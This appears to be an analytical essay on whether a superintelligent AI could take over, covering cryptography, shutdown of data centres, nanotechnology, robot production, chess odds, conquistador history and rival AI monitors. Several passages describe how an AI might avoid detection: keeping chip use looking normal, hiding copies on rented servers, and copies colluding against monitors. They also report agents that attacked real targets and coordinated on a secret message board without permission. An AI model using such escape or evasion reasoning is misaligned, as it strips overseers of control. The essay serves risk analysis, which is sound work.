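Defenders might eventually make some software immune to whole classes of attack. The kernel seL4, which has about 8,700 lines of code, has a mathematical proof that it does what its specification requires. Experts took years to write that proof, and the Linux kernel is far larger, at about 40 million lines. But AI has become very good at writing proofs that a computer can check, so far more software could get this protection. Even a superintelligence cannot find a flaw that does not exist, but it could still look for mistakes in the specification, the hardware or the behaviour of the people who use the system.

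### Would cryptography hold?

Cryptography keeps messages secret and lets a computer check that an update comes from the software's maker. A superintelligence that could break cryptography would find steps 2 and 3 much easier, because it could forge updates that billions of devices would accept.

Trying every key is a hopeless way to break the widely used cipher AES, which has at least 2^128 possible keys, or about 3.4 × 10^38. If testing each key erased 10,000 bits of information, a one-gigawatt computer working at the Landauer limit, the theoretical minimum energy for erasing a bit, would take about 300,000 years to test them all. Today's chips are hundreds of thousands of times less efficient than that. Testing every key of the 256-bit version would take 3.4 × 10^38 times longer.

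A superintelligence would look for a shortcut instead. No one has proved that shortcuts do not exist for AES or any other method that protects the internet. RSA, for example, relies on the prime factors of a very large number being hard to find, and Peter Shor showed in 1994 that a large enough quantum computer could find them quickly. The US standards agency NIST published replacements in 2024 that should resist quantum computers, but they rely on newer mathematics. SIKE, another candidate replacement, had survived years of scrutiny when two researchers broke it in 2022, in about an hour on a single processor core.

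The complexity results of 2026 do not break any cipher in use, because neither the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis nor the new method of multiplying matrices has a practical application. The flaws AI found in OpenSSL were mistakes in the program and do not weaken the mathematics behind its encryption.

The complexity results do weaken the argument that we can be confident because experts have failed for decades to find a shortcut, since experts had also believed the Exponential Time Hypothesis for decades. Ciphers such as AES seem fairly safe because they have no neat mathematical structure for a new theorem to exploit. It would be less surprising if a superintelligence found a fast way to factor large numbers than if it found a fast way to break those ciphers.

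Attackers rarely need to break the mathematics behind cryptography. The cryptographer Adi Shamir observed that cryptography is "typically bypassed, not penetrated". An attacker who controls a phone can read its messages after the phone has decrypted them, and SolarWinds customers accepted the malicious update because it carried the company's genuine signature. Strong cryptography would slow a superintelligence down, but how well it protects a computer depends on how secure the keys are.

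### Disconnected machines and the off switch

Some of the most important systems, including many military ones, aren't connected to the internet, which makes them harder to attack but not safe. The Stuxnet malware, which researchers discovered in 2010 and generally attribute to the United States and Israel, reached an isolated Iranian nuclear plant on USB drives and damaged about a thousand centrifuges. But the attackers had prepared for years and had detailed knowledge of the plant's equipment, and Iran replaced the centrifuges. Attackers also can't easily change malware once it is on a disconnected machine, so they have to get the plan right in advance.

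People can also take back control by hand. When hackers cut the power to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers in December 2015, engineers drove to the substations and restored it within hours by operating the switches manually.

AI is unusually easy to switch off in one respect, because it needs so much electricity. A 300-megawatt data centre cannot move, and its owners, the power company or the government can disconnect it. Backup generators might keep it going for a few days. A superintelligence that controlled every computer in the building still could not stop someone from opening a circuit breaker outside, unless it also had robots, weapons or human allies.

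However, people have to notice an attack before they can stop it. The agents in the AI Security Institute's incident began acting against real targets on July 25, and the institute didn't discover this until July 28, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic. It then stopped every run within an hour. A superintelligence could be more careful than those agents, working slowly and keeping its use of the chips looking normal.

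People also have to be willing to shut data centres down. Cloud data centres serve hospitals, banks and food suppliers as well as AI companies, so switching them all off would do enormous damage. A government might hesitate for weeks if it did not know which sites were running the AI, or if it expected rival countries to leave theirs on. A superintelligence that had hidden a few copies of itself on rented servers could survive the loss of its main data centre and wait for the power to come back.

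Openly taking control of most of the world's computers and keeping them from their owners looks very difficult, because an AI would have to defend buildings and power lines as well as software. Secretly using a large share of one developer's chips looks much easier, and AI systems already have many of the skills needed. An AI could do a great deal of thinking with those chips, but to keep using them it would have to avoid giving anyone a reason to cut the power.

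## How quickly could it turn ideas into physical technology?

An AI would need its own machines, factories and power stations to keep running without people's cooperation. Premise 6 requires it to turn new designs for such things into working technology within weeks or months.

Even in one of the fastest projects in the history of medicine, testing and manufacturing took up almost all of the time. In January 2020, Moderna settled on the design of its COVID-19 vaccine two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. American regulators authorised the vaccine eleven months later. A perfect designer could have saved only those two days, though it might have saved much more during the decades of research that made a two-day design possible.

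### Machines that copy themselves

The boldest case for premise 6 relies on very small machines. In *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that nature is already full of them. Algae are microscopic solar-powered factories that can double in number in less than a day. They contain ribosomes, molecular machines that read genetic instructions and assemble the proteins described. In other organisms, some of the proteins that ribosomes assemble make wood or bone.

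Yudkowsky and Soares expect a good engineer to do much better than nature, because evolution can reach a design only through small changes that are each useful at the time. This is why the nerve from a giraffe's brain to its throat runs down the neck, loops around an artery near the heart and comes back up. Evolution also builds mostly with proteins, and the forces that hold a folded protein in shape are at least ten times weaker than the bonds in diamond. To show what stronger materials might allow, Yudkowsky and Soares cite Robert Freitas's 1998 design for artificial red blood cells. The cells would deliver 236 times as much oxygen as the same volume of natural ones, but nobody has built them.

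Many of these ideas come from the engineer Eric Drexler, whose 1992 book *Nanosystems* analysed what people could make by mechanosynthesis, pushing molecules into exact positions so that they bond there instead of letting them collide at random in a liquid. Factories that worked this way could build more factories. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, Drexler's deliberately conservative calculations imply that they could double in number every hour.

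At that rate, a single machine weighing a trillionth of a gram, about as much as a bacterium, would grow into 1,000 tonnes of machinery in 70 doublings, or just under three days. The need for energy might slow this growth. Extracting a kilogram of carbon from carbon dioxide takes at least 33 megajoules, so if the machines were made of carbon from the air, the last doubling alone would need at least 4.6 gigawatts for an hour. That is the output of four or five large nuclear reactors, or all the midday sunlight on about five square kilometres. But even a hundredfold delay in the last few doublings would add only weeks. Premise 6 would then depend almost entirely on how long it took to build the first machine.

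Algae show that self-copying machines can exist, but they are little evidence of how long a new kind would take to develop. Biologists have spent decades trying to build a living cell from raw chemicals, even with countless working examples to study. *Grey Goo Is Unlikely* adds that chemistry pushes tiny self-copying machines towards the solutions life already uses. For example, a very small machine would have difficulty making metal parts for its own motor, and a motor driven by ions instead starts to resemble the ones in living cells.

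Yudkowsky and Soares's best guess is that development would be fast, because they think the difficulty is mostly cognitive and the testing would not take very long. Near-omnipotence would require nanotechnology or something about as powerful, but they say their argument about catastrophe does not, and the takeover story in their book leaves nanotechnology out.

### Drexler against Smalley

Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, thought Drexler's machines were impossible. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduced an exchange of letters between them. Smalley had argued that a machine would need a finger for every atom it controlled, and that the fingers would be too fat to fit and too sticky to release the atoms. Drexler replied that none of his designs had such fingers, and that a machine has to position only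 the molecule because its atoms are already bonded to one another.

Smalley then made the better objection that if a robot arm pushes two molecules together, they will react, "but most of the time it won't be the reaction you want". Controlling the reaction would take something like an enzyme. The enzymes we know work in water, and chemistry in water cannot make steel or a silicon crystal. Drexler proposed choosing different conditions or a different product whenever a reaction went wrong. Smalley doubted that more than a very few reactions would ever work reliably.

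*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) pointed out that these objections apply to mechanosynthesis, not to self-copying, which every bacterium does. But Drexler's designs depend on mechanosynthesis, and for a long time nobody could test it properly. GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, an older review, found little agreement on whether such manufacturing was feasible, let alone when it might arrive.

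*Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, an essay by a computational physicist, describes Freitas and Merkle's attempt to turn the theory into a nanofactory. They planned programmable, large-scale assembly by 2023 and commercial nanofactories by 2030. Their only experimental team, led by Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham, spent ten months on diamond and got a few blurry images. Whenever the microscope's tip lost its shape, the team had to move it to a metal sample to repair it, then bring it back. The simulations were also unreliable. In one, the best tool for placing carbon on diamond failed four times out of five, but in a later one it succeeded every time. The essay concluded that the research was "fairly dead".

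It has since revived. In 2026 the Canadian company CBN Nano Technologies, whose researchers include Freitas and Merkle, published two sets of experiments on silicon. In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) pressed a molecule carrying a pair of carbon atoms against a bare silicon surface 197 times. The molecule left its carbon on the surface in 107 attempts, or 54%, and often pulled out a silicon atom instead. Theory was little help in predicting the outcome, partly because two of the bonds that might break differ in strength by only about half a percent.

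This is roughly what Smalley expected, but the researchers then redesigned the molecule, replacing a germanium atom with carbon and shortening its legs. The new version removed a silicon atom in all 163 attempts. In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (2026), Cowie, Deimert and colleagues changed the surface instead. They covered the silicon with hydrogen and exposed only the two atoms where they wanted the carbon to attach. The carbon went to the right place in 184 of 197 attempts, or 93%. They drew an X with nine pairs of carbon atoms, and in other experiments they joined pairs into chains of four. All of this worked in a vacuum without enzymes, so Drexler's advice to choose different conditions was right for these reactions.

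A nanofactory is still very far away. The carbon experiments took place at 4 kelvins, close to absolute zero, and each molecule delivered one load. The researchers also lowered the surface towards the molecule in tiny steps, taking a new image after each one. One of Drexler's simpler designs, a gear, has about 3,500 atoms. If a machine placed two atoms at a time and each step worked 93% of the time, the chance of completing the gear without a mistake would be less than one in 10^50. Cutting the error rate from 7% to 0.01% would raise the chance to 84%. Correcting mistakes during assembly would also help, and Blue and colleagues have already removed some stray silicon atoms.

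Drexler now puts more hope in proteins. In *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, he argues that AI has removed the main obstacle to designing them, which reopens a route he first proposed in 1981. Engineers would use proteins to build simple molecular machines, use those to build better ones, and so on. He says the chain of developments "remains long" and passes through several generations of materials and devices. If it took six generations and each needed three months of building and testing, the last would be ready after 18 months, even if the AI designed every generation instantly.

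The history of mechanosynthesis casts doubt on Drexler's expectation that design will be the bottleneck and AI will set the pace. Moriarty's team had a design for a tool but no way to see the surface. *Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence* argues similarly that the AI would need good laboratories to build prototypes and report in detail how they failed.

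### Waiting for the world

Genewein and colleagues list two limits on superintelligence that apply here. The "real time" limit is that physical processes run at their own speed, so an AI has to wait for the results of any experiment it cannot simulate accurately enough, such as one on a living organism. The "physical manipulation" limit is that some arrangements of matter are impossible with finite space and energy, and the rest take time and resources to build.

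Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives a longer account. Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), imagines millions of AIs that are each smarter than a Nobel Prize winner and work at 10 to 100 times human speed, and asks what would still hold them back. He names five factors:

- the speed of the outside world, since cells grow and materials react at their own pace
- a shortage of data, for which Amodei, like Kelly, gives the example of particle physics
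- complexity, because some systems are too chaotic for anyone to predict or untangle
- constraints from people, such as laws, habits and the rules for clinical trials
- the laws of physics

A hostile AI might ignore some of the human constraints, as Amodei acknowledges, but it would face the other four.

A simple calculation shows how much waiting matters. If thinking takes up a fraction p of a project's time and becomes s times as fast, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

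1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

Suppose a five-year project is 80% thinking and 20% waiting for experiments. If thinking became a thousand times as fast, the four years of thinking would shrink to about a day and a half, but the experiments would still take a year. The whole project would speed up by a factor of 1/(0.2 + 0.0008), or about 5.

This calculation treats the experiments as fixed, and Yudkowsky and Soares object to that in *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*. A better thinker can notice that old data already contain the answer, find a quicker test, run many tests side by side, or build something that works whichever theory is true. Suppose the year of waiting consists of twelve experiments, each lasting a month and each starting when the last one ends. In this table, every row keeps the changes from the rows above it:

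| What changes | Thinking | Experiments | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48 months | 12 months | 1 |
| Thinking becomes 1,000 times as fast | 1.5 days | 12 months | 5 |
| Half the experiments turn out to be unnecessary | 1.5 days | 6 months | 10 |
| The AI runs the rest two at a time | 1.5 days | 3 months | 20 |
| Each experiment takes half as long | 1.5 days | 6 weeks | 39 |

After the second row, all of the improvement comes from thinking better rather than faster. The project now takes six weeks, which is fast enough for premise 6. But the last three rows are assumptions, and how realistic they are depends on the field. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of general relativity, which careful physicists could accept before the eclipse test of 1919 because it explained existing observations of Mercury's orbit. Physics is a favourable case because one short theory can account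 for a huge number of measurements, whereas there is probably no short theory of which drugs damage the liver.

Running tests side by side can also require many more tests, and enough laboratories to run them all at once. Ten yes-or-no tests in a row can pick out one of 1,024 possibilities, but an AI that wanted the answer in a single round might have to test every possibility. That would be ten times as fast but take about a hundred times as many tests.

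They also cite the Human Genome Project, which finished two years early because researchers kept improving their methods and equipment. It mapped most of the genome in the final two years. This shows that people can work on a bottleneck instead of waiting. But the project took 13 years, and most of that time passed before the better equipment was ready.

Amodei also expects intelligence to find ways around the other factors over time, for instance by inventing experiments on cells that replace slower ones on animals. He thinks more talented researchers could make the most important biological discoveries at least ten times as often. His main example is CRISPR, which uses part of a bacterial immune system that biologists had known about for 25 years before anyone realized it could be used to edit genes. He expects AI to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten.

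A commenter in *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a discussion of Amodei's essay, asks how anyone can be confident that there is no way to speed up or avoid most of these bottlenecks. Nobody can be confident of that, but near-omnipotence requires the AI to get around nearly all of them within months, and even Amodei's radical forecast allows years.

### Proteins, drugs and automated laboratories

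Protein design comes closest to what premise 6 requires. Google DeepMind reported in 2024 that its AlphaProteo system had designed proteins that attach to seven of eight targets. For those seven, between 9% and 88% of the designs worked, depending on the target. In 2025 the company Chai Discovery had its AI design up to 20 antibodies for each of 52 targets. About 16% of the antibodies attached as intended, at least one worked for half of the targets, and the process took less than two weeks. Earlier computational methods had needed far more attempts.

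Attaching to a target is an unusually convenient goal because a laboratory can check it in days. Finding out whether the protein cures anybody takes much longer. According to the industry group BIO, drugs approved between 2011 and 2020 took an average of 10.5 years to get from their first human trial to approval, and only 7.9% of the drugs that entered trials were approved. If discovering a drug takes another five years, an AI that discovered drugs instantly would make the whole process only about 1.5 times as fast.

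AI-designed drugs fit this pattern so far. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the target and design the molecule for rentosertib, a treatment for a lung disease. The company found a candidate in about 18 months and began human trials in less than 30. In 2025 it published encouraging results from a trial with 71 patients, but larger trials were still to come. Jayatunga and colleagues (2024) found that 80–90% of AI-discovered drugs passed the first phase of trials, which mainly tests safety, compared with roughly half of drugs in general. About 40% passed the second phase, which tests whether a drug works. That was no better than usual, though only a few drugs had reached that phase.

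This suggests that AI has become better at designing safe molecules than at predicting which ones will help patients. A superintelligence would presumably understand disease better, and one that ignored regulators could skip the paperwork they require. But testing whether a drug prevents a slow-developing disease would still take years, unless the AI found an earlier sign that reliably predicted the result.

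Automated laboratories could supply the experiments. In 2023 researchers in Berkeley reported that in 17 days their robotic A-Lab had made 41 of the 58 new materials they had asked for. Other chemists re-examined the data and argued that the lab had made no new materials, because its software had misidentified many of the products. In early 2026 OpenAI connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory run by Ginkgo Bioworks, where it tested over 36,000 mixtures for making proteins outside cells and cut the production cost by 40%. Such a laboratory can work through the night and try far more combinations than a person could. But engineers have to build it for a particular kind of experiment, and people have to restock and repair it.

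### How fast could factories double?

If nanotechnology takes too long, an AI might rely on robots of ordinary size. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and that output had been doubling every six months. They don't trust this trend, because the numbers are tiny and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing. Output of four-legged robots was about 81,000 and doubled every ten months. Output of robotic arms, a much older product, takes about eight years to double.

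Suppose humanoids became able to do most manual work and demand for them surged at the end of 2027. Denain and Rivière think that by the end of 2030 the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million a year, and that 5 to 10 million is plausible. Much of the first year would go into building factories, which takes six to nine months in China at best and more than two years in most Western countries. After that, the main shortage would probably be reducers, precision gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb. The world makes enough of the scarcest types for about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if no other industry gets any.

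Wartime production suggests similar speeds. In the Second World War, American output of fighter planes grew 2.8-fold a year, doubling every eight months. The United States also built a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing in four years, with the government paying.

These estimates assume that ordinary people manage the expansion, and they mostly leave out robots that build other robots. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar include both AI management and robots that build robots in *The Industrial Explosion* (Forethought, 2025). They estimate that robot factories using today's physical technology could copy themselves about once a year if AI did all the thinking, and that much smaller machines might eventually do it in days or weeks. In Forethought's July 2026 podcast *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, the physicist Damon Binder used tables of how much every industry buys from every other to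 estimate how fast whole economies could grow if labour were free. He found that they could double roughly every year, even under conservative assumptions and heavy regulation.

| What doubles | Doubling time | Time to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
| Output of robotic arms, 2022–2025 | 8 years | 82 years |
| Economy with free labour | 1 year | 10 years |
| Output of four-legged robots, 2022–2025 | 10 months | 8 years |
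| American fighter production in wartime | 8 months | 7 years |
| Small machines that copy themselves in a week | 1 week | 10 weeks |
| Drexler's nanofactories | 1 hour | 10 hours |

An economy that doubled every year would transform the world, since today's takes more than 20 years to double. It would still be too slow for premise 6, because after six months the AI might have finished only its first new factory. Only the machines in the last two rows are fast enough, and nobody knows how to build them.

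Doubling times matter less if a few machines are enough. An AI that needed a hundred copies of a new device might get them from an existing workshop in a few weeks, if the workshop had suitable tools and the design worked. Ukraine's production of small drones began in improvised workshops and grew to millions a year. But near-omnipotence means being able to achieve almost any physically possible outcome, and many of these, such as replacing the world's power stations, require an enormous amount of building.

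### Using people first

Billions of people can already do physical work, so an AI does not have to wait for robots. It could hire people or recruit them under a false name. Davidson and Hadshar think that human workers directed by AI could increase physical output tenfold within a few years, before robots replaced them. A superintelligence could tell an inexperienced mechanic exactly which bolt to turn, so it might get expert work from people with very little training.

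The drawback is that the AI would depend on those people. Denain and Rivière estimate that making ten million humanoid robots a year would take factories with the floor space of about 20 of Tesla's largest, 40,000 workers to build the factories and another 40,000 to 120,000 to run them. The AI could hide its intentions, since the workers would not need to know whom the robots would really obey. But the factories would be impossible to hide, and the AI would need land, permits, electricity and thousands of suppliers. Any government that became suspicious could stop the work.

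Governments might also want the factories. If two countries were competing, each might build robots as fast as it could and see the AI's advice as an advantage over the other. The AI could then expand very quickly with little deception. But it would depend on their cooperation, and a nearly omnipotent AI would have to be able to succeed even if they opposed it.

A superintelligence would depend less on human workers as robots took over more of the work. To replace those workers entirely, robots would have to mine ore, maintain the power grid and make computer chips, as well as assemble other robots. Chips may be the hardest part, because the most advanced ones come from a few factories whose machines contain parts from thousands of suppliers. Until robots could do all of this, an AI without human workers would eventually have no working computers to run on.

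## Could it win against people who resist and against other AIs?

An AI that was still building its factories would have to deal with anyone who wanted to stop it. Premise 7 is that it would win against everyone who resisted and against AIs nearly as capable as itself.

Whether a superintelligence could win depends on its opponents as much as on its own abilities. The Dutch have kept the sea out of low-lying land for centuries with dykes and pumps. The sea is powerful, but a human enemy would also look for the weakest dyke and change its approach when engineers strengthened it. Skills that give almost complete control over a passive world give much less control over people who adapt, and less still if those people own most of the world's resources or have AI of their own.

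### Chess without a queen

Chess gives an unusually clean measure of how far skill can make up for missing resources, because a strong player can start with fewer pieces. Players call this giving odds.

A blogger with a rating of about 1100, titotal, in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, tried it against Stockfish, which has a rating of about 3549. On the standard rating scale, a player who is D points stronger should on average score

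1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

points per game, so the blogger could expect about one win in 1.3 million games. But when Stockfish started without its queen, titotal won nine games out of ten. Without two bishops, Stockfish won about half the time. Without a rook it was much harder to beat, and titotal needed about 50 games to win one.

The blogger traded pieces to increase the advantage. By the usual count, a queen is worth 9 points and a full set 39, so titotal began with 39 points to Stockfish's 30, a 30% advantage. After both sides had lost all their bishops and knights, the count was 27 to 18, a 50% advantage, and Stockfish had fewer pieces left for setting traps. titotal concluded that some imbalances are too large for any amount of intelligence to overcome, so it isn't obvious that a superintelligence would beat a much better equipped humanity.

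Another essay, *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, uses chess to argue that superintelligence is not omnipotence. It estimates that losing a queen would cut the rating of the program AlphaZero from about 3500 to 1500, so a grandmaster rated 2500 should beat it easily. By the formula above, the grandmaster would score 99.7%.

That estimate now looks badly wrong for fast games. Volunteers have since trained versions of Leela Chess Zero, a free program based on the ideas behind AlphaZero, specifically to play with missing pieces. Stockfish chooses moves on the assumption that its opponent will reply perfectly. Lichess' *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* explains why Leela instead plays some objectively worse moves that people tend to answer badly. Leela also avoids swapping pieces, because being behind 9 to 8 is better than being behind 5 to 4, as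 the grandmaster Larry Kaufman points out in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Kaufman, 2025).

The table lists results from 2025 and 2026. Bullet games give each player about a minute, blitz games about three minutes and classical games an hour or more.

| Leela starts without | Opponent | Speed | Leela's score – opponent's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| a knight | Fabiano Caruana | blitz | 8.5–0.5 |
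| a knight | Hikaru Nakamura | blitz | 14–2 |
| a knight | Joel Benjamin | classical | 3.5–4.5 |
| a rook | Hikaru Nakamura | blitz | 9.5–4.5 |
| a rook | 17 players, average rating 2166 | classical | 22–9 |
| a queen, with the opponent missing a knight | Jeffery Xiong | blitz | 14–20 |
| a queen | Hikaru Nakamura | bullet | level |

Caruana and Nakamura were each ranked second in the world when they lost at knight odds, according to *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Blass, 2025) and *Man and machine* (McShane, 2025). *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (Leela Chess Zero, 2026) reports that Xiong won a public challenge that every other grandmaster and international master who tried it lost. In *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, one player compares facing Leela to playing chess while tired, because the blunders keep coming.

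People do much better with time to think. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) calculates that Leela without a rook played like someone rated 2909 in blitz but only 2321 in classical games, although it moved at blitz speed in both. The opponents were different, and many in Jerusalem were teenagers who were probably better than their ratings, but these differences probably don't account for a gap of almost 600 points. Even with the extra time, players in Jerusalem won at rook odds only in games where their accuracy was at least 97%, as measured by Stockfish. Kaufman estimates that in classical chess a player rated about 2400 would be even with Leela at rook odds, and one rated about 2600 would be even at knight odds. He bases the knight figure partly on only two games from the tournament.

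If real conflicts are similar, an AI would have a larger advantage in a crisis lasting minutes than in a struggle lasting years. Some handicaps, such as having only a king, are too large for any skill to overcome. But people who knew chess well misjudged how large a handicap had to be before skill couldn't overcome it, and we know far less about conflicts with a superintelligence.

Extra pieces are also worth less to a player who can't use them. Kaufman, whom titotal quotes, thinks an extra knight is worth about 1,000 rating points to an international master but perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old. Humanity's armies and money would similarly be of little use if nobody knew where to direct them.

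Chess leaves out much of what matters in a real conflict. Both players see the whole board, the rules never change, and neither player can invent new pieces or persuade the other's pieces to switch sides. As titotal acknowledges, secrets, inventions and betrayals all favour the more intelligent side. One commenter adds that a capable AI would hide the conflict from people until it had practically won. But chess also leaves out some options people would have, such as bombing the building where the AI is running. Leela's opponents also have to play without a computer's help. With an extra knight and Stockfish choosing the moves, even titotal would almost certainly beat Leela.

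### Cortés and his allies

In a real war, a side can gain forces it didn't start with, and small groups have sometimes defeated large societies this way. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 Spaniards, and the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, fell in August 1521. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor with fewer than 200 men. Between about 1506 and 1513 the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque took several of the most important ports around the Indian Ocean.

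Kokotajlo argues from these cases, in *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, that an AI would not have to be stronger than the rest of the world combined to take over. The Spaniards' guns took two minutes to reload, so they fought mostly with swords, and many of them swapped their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good. Kokotajlo thinks conquest is largely diplomacy. A conqueror persuades people to obey by looking like the probable winner, defeats one rival, and then uses that rival's forces against the next.

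A simple model shows how much it helps to fight rivals one at a time. During the First World War the engineer Frederick Lanchester proposed that when every soldier can fire at every enemy,

strength of an army = quality of each soldier × (number of soldiers)²

Suppose a small army faces ten others of the same size. If the ten fight together, they are 10² = 100 times as strong as one of them alone, so the small army needs soldiers more than 100 times as effective to win. If it can fight them one at a time, their strengths add up to only 10, so soldiers just over ten times as effective are enough. It needs even less of an advantage if the armies it defeats join its side. Real battles are messier, but the model explains why a conqueror would work hard to keep its opponents divided.

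Cortés was extremely good at recruiting local allies. The story that 500 Spaniards toppled an empire by themselves is a "blatant falsehood", according to an article from Oxford University Press (2021), because it ignores tens of thousands of local guides, warriors and translators. By common estimates, roughly 1,000 to 1,400 Spaniards took part in the siege of Tenochtitlan alongside 50,000 to 200,000 allies, so they made up less than 3% of the attackers. Many of the allies, such as the Tlaxcalans, were old enemies of the Aztecs and had their own reasons to fight. Another article from Oxford University Press describes how local people, including former Aztec subjects, joined the attack in large numbers once the defenders were retreating.

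Disease also helped the Spaniards. A man on Pánfilo de Narváez's expedition from Cuba brought smallpox to Mexico in 1520, according to *Towards a Comprehensive Definition of Pandemics and Strategies for Prevention*. The epidemic killed the new Aztec ruler, Cuitláhuac, and smallpox reached the Inca Empire before the Spaniards did. *Megadrought and Megadeath in 16th Century Mexico* (Acuna-Soto, Stahle and colleagues, 2002) puts the deaths in Mexico at 5 to 8 million. Historians disagree about this number, and *Spanish and Nahuatl Views on Smallpox and Demographic Catastrophe* quotes one who denies that any such catastrophe happened in 1520.

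Cortés also gained reinforcements from Narváez's force of about 900. He attacked it with fewer than 300 Spaniards and some local warriors, captured Narváez, and persuaded most of his men to change sides. A few weeks later, Cortés lost hundreds of men while fleeing Tenochtitlan. Without Narváez's men and the Tlaxcalans, that defeat might have ended the conquest.

Disease does not explain Albuquerque's success, because people around the Indian Ocean already had the same diseases as Europeans. But the Portuguese mostly controlled ports and sea routes, where their ships gave them an advantage, and they never conquered the large states inland.

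Failures are also easy to overlook. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay written with extensive help from AI, lists Cortés and Pizarro alongside the Normans, the East India Company and many others who gained power over larger societies, but a list of successes doesn't show how often such attempts work. Kokotajlo guesses that between six and twelve other expeditions wandered around the Americas, found little and starved. In one of the worst, Narváez led about 300 men inland from the Florida coast in 1528, and only four reached Mexico. Opponents also learned. The Mapuche of southern Chile adopted horses, killed the Spanish governor in 1553 and stayed independent for another three centuries.

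The conquests are good evidence that a small group can take over a divided society without overwhelming strength, which supports the possibility of a decisive advantage. An AI might find similar divisions between governments that distrust each other, and it could try to create an epidemic deliberately, while the conquistadors brought one by accident. But Cortés needed two years, came close to disaster and depended on allies who could have refused to help him, whereas a nearly omnipotent AI would have to win even if all of humanity united against it.

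### How far ahead is the leader?

Cortés's opponents also had no Spanish soldiers fighting for them. An AI's opponents might have comparable AIs, depending on how far ahead its developer was.

The leading developers' AI systems seem close in capability today. AI systems at OpenAI and at Anthropic each refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026. In Epoch AI's test of whether models could invent a training technique, OpenAI's model did better than Anthropic's, but both did far worse than the human researchers.

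Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trailed the best closed models by only about three months on average. In hacking, too, they lag by months. Effective compute is growing about tenfold a year, so a six-month lead amounts to about a threefold advantage, far less than a thousandfold one.

Tests of released models can miss a larger gap, because companies also have unreleased models. The Claude model that found the core of Anthropic's algorithm for 3-SAT was one of them. A company that kept its best model for its own research could pull far ahead while its public products looked ordinary. The two refutations in the same month suggest that no such gap had opened between OpenAI and Anthropic by October, at least in mathematics.

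The gap could grow quickly if AI research accelerated as much as the more extreme forecasts predict. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a Lawfare review (Kraus, 2025), reports that Yudkowsky and Soares expect a fight between humanity and a superintelligence to resemble "a cavalry regiment from 1825" against a modern army. With a gap of that size, numbers and alliances would hardly matter. But a modern army has two centuries of inventions and the factories to build them. A superintelligence that had just finished training would have designs at most, and its rivals would still own nearly all the factories.

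### Would other AIs hold it back?

Kraus argues that a superintelligence might struggle to defeat everyone who wanted to prevent a takeover, because by then there could be billions of highly competent AI agents as well as billions of people. Cheap, fast models could read a more powerful AI's memories, outputs and emails and look for signs of a plot. An AI that had to hide from these monitors while doing its ordinary work would find it harder to steal its own weights or get into a biology laboratory. titotal similarly suggests that a less intelligent AI that people could control might help them defeat a more intelligent one.

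The defenders might also be more alert than takeover stories assume. Kraus points out that the AI in Yudkowsky and Soares's story can solve the Riemann hypothesis, yet the world still has no meaningful AI regulation and intelligence agencies blame the AI's cyberattacks on human hackers. In reality, investigators traced the attack on Hugging Face to AI agents months before Claude helped prove the Riemann hypothesis. However, those agents were not trying very hard to avoid blame, and a superintelligence might try harder.

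An AI could also face opposition that nobody organised. If markets, societies and ecosystems react as Reason's reviewer expects, an AI's success will depend on their responses as well as its own actions. The Hunt brothers met this kind of opposition when they tried to corner the silver market. Their buying helped push the price from about $6 an ounce in early 1979 to almost $50 in January 1980. People sold their family silverware, the exchange restricted purchases with borrowed money, and by the end of March the price had fallen below $11.

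A superintelligence would presumably foresee such reactions better than the Hunts did, but it could not prevent them all. This is a good reason to doubt that it could bring about almost any outcome it liked, but a weaker reason to feel safe, because markets also help anyone who can pay. Suppliers would raise the price of chips for an AI, but they would still sell it the chips.

In reply to the argument about rival AIs, Yudkowsky and Soares say that people would not know how to keep any of the AIs on humanity's side, so the AIs could cooperate with each other and leave us out. Kraus answers that making AIs loyal might be easier than Yudkowsky and Soares think, and that even imperfect success might be enough to prevent widespread collusion.

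A secret plot is certainly fragile if its members are independent. If 100 AIs knew about it and each had a 2% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one would do so is

1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 87%.

But if all 100 were copies of one model and behaved identically, the chance would be only 2%. A company that uses copies of a model to monitor that same model may therefore get much less protection than the number of monitors suggests. The secret message board in the Hugging Face attack shows that AIs from one developer can coordinate without permission, but it isn't evidence that AIs from competing developers would trust each other. An AI would have a reason to expose a rival's plot, since grateful humans might give it more freedom and computing power.

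AIs could also cooperate openly, or compete without protecting anyone else. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* gives the example of the European powers, which divided Africa by negotiating among themselves. They were serious rivals, but their rivalry did not protect most Africans. Rivalry sometimes protects a weaker party. Siam lost territory to Britain and France but remained independent, partly because each preferred a buffer state to a border with the other. People might survive between competing AIs for similar reasons, as long as they had something to offer or the AIs could not agree on how to divide them.

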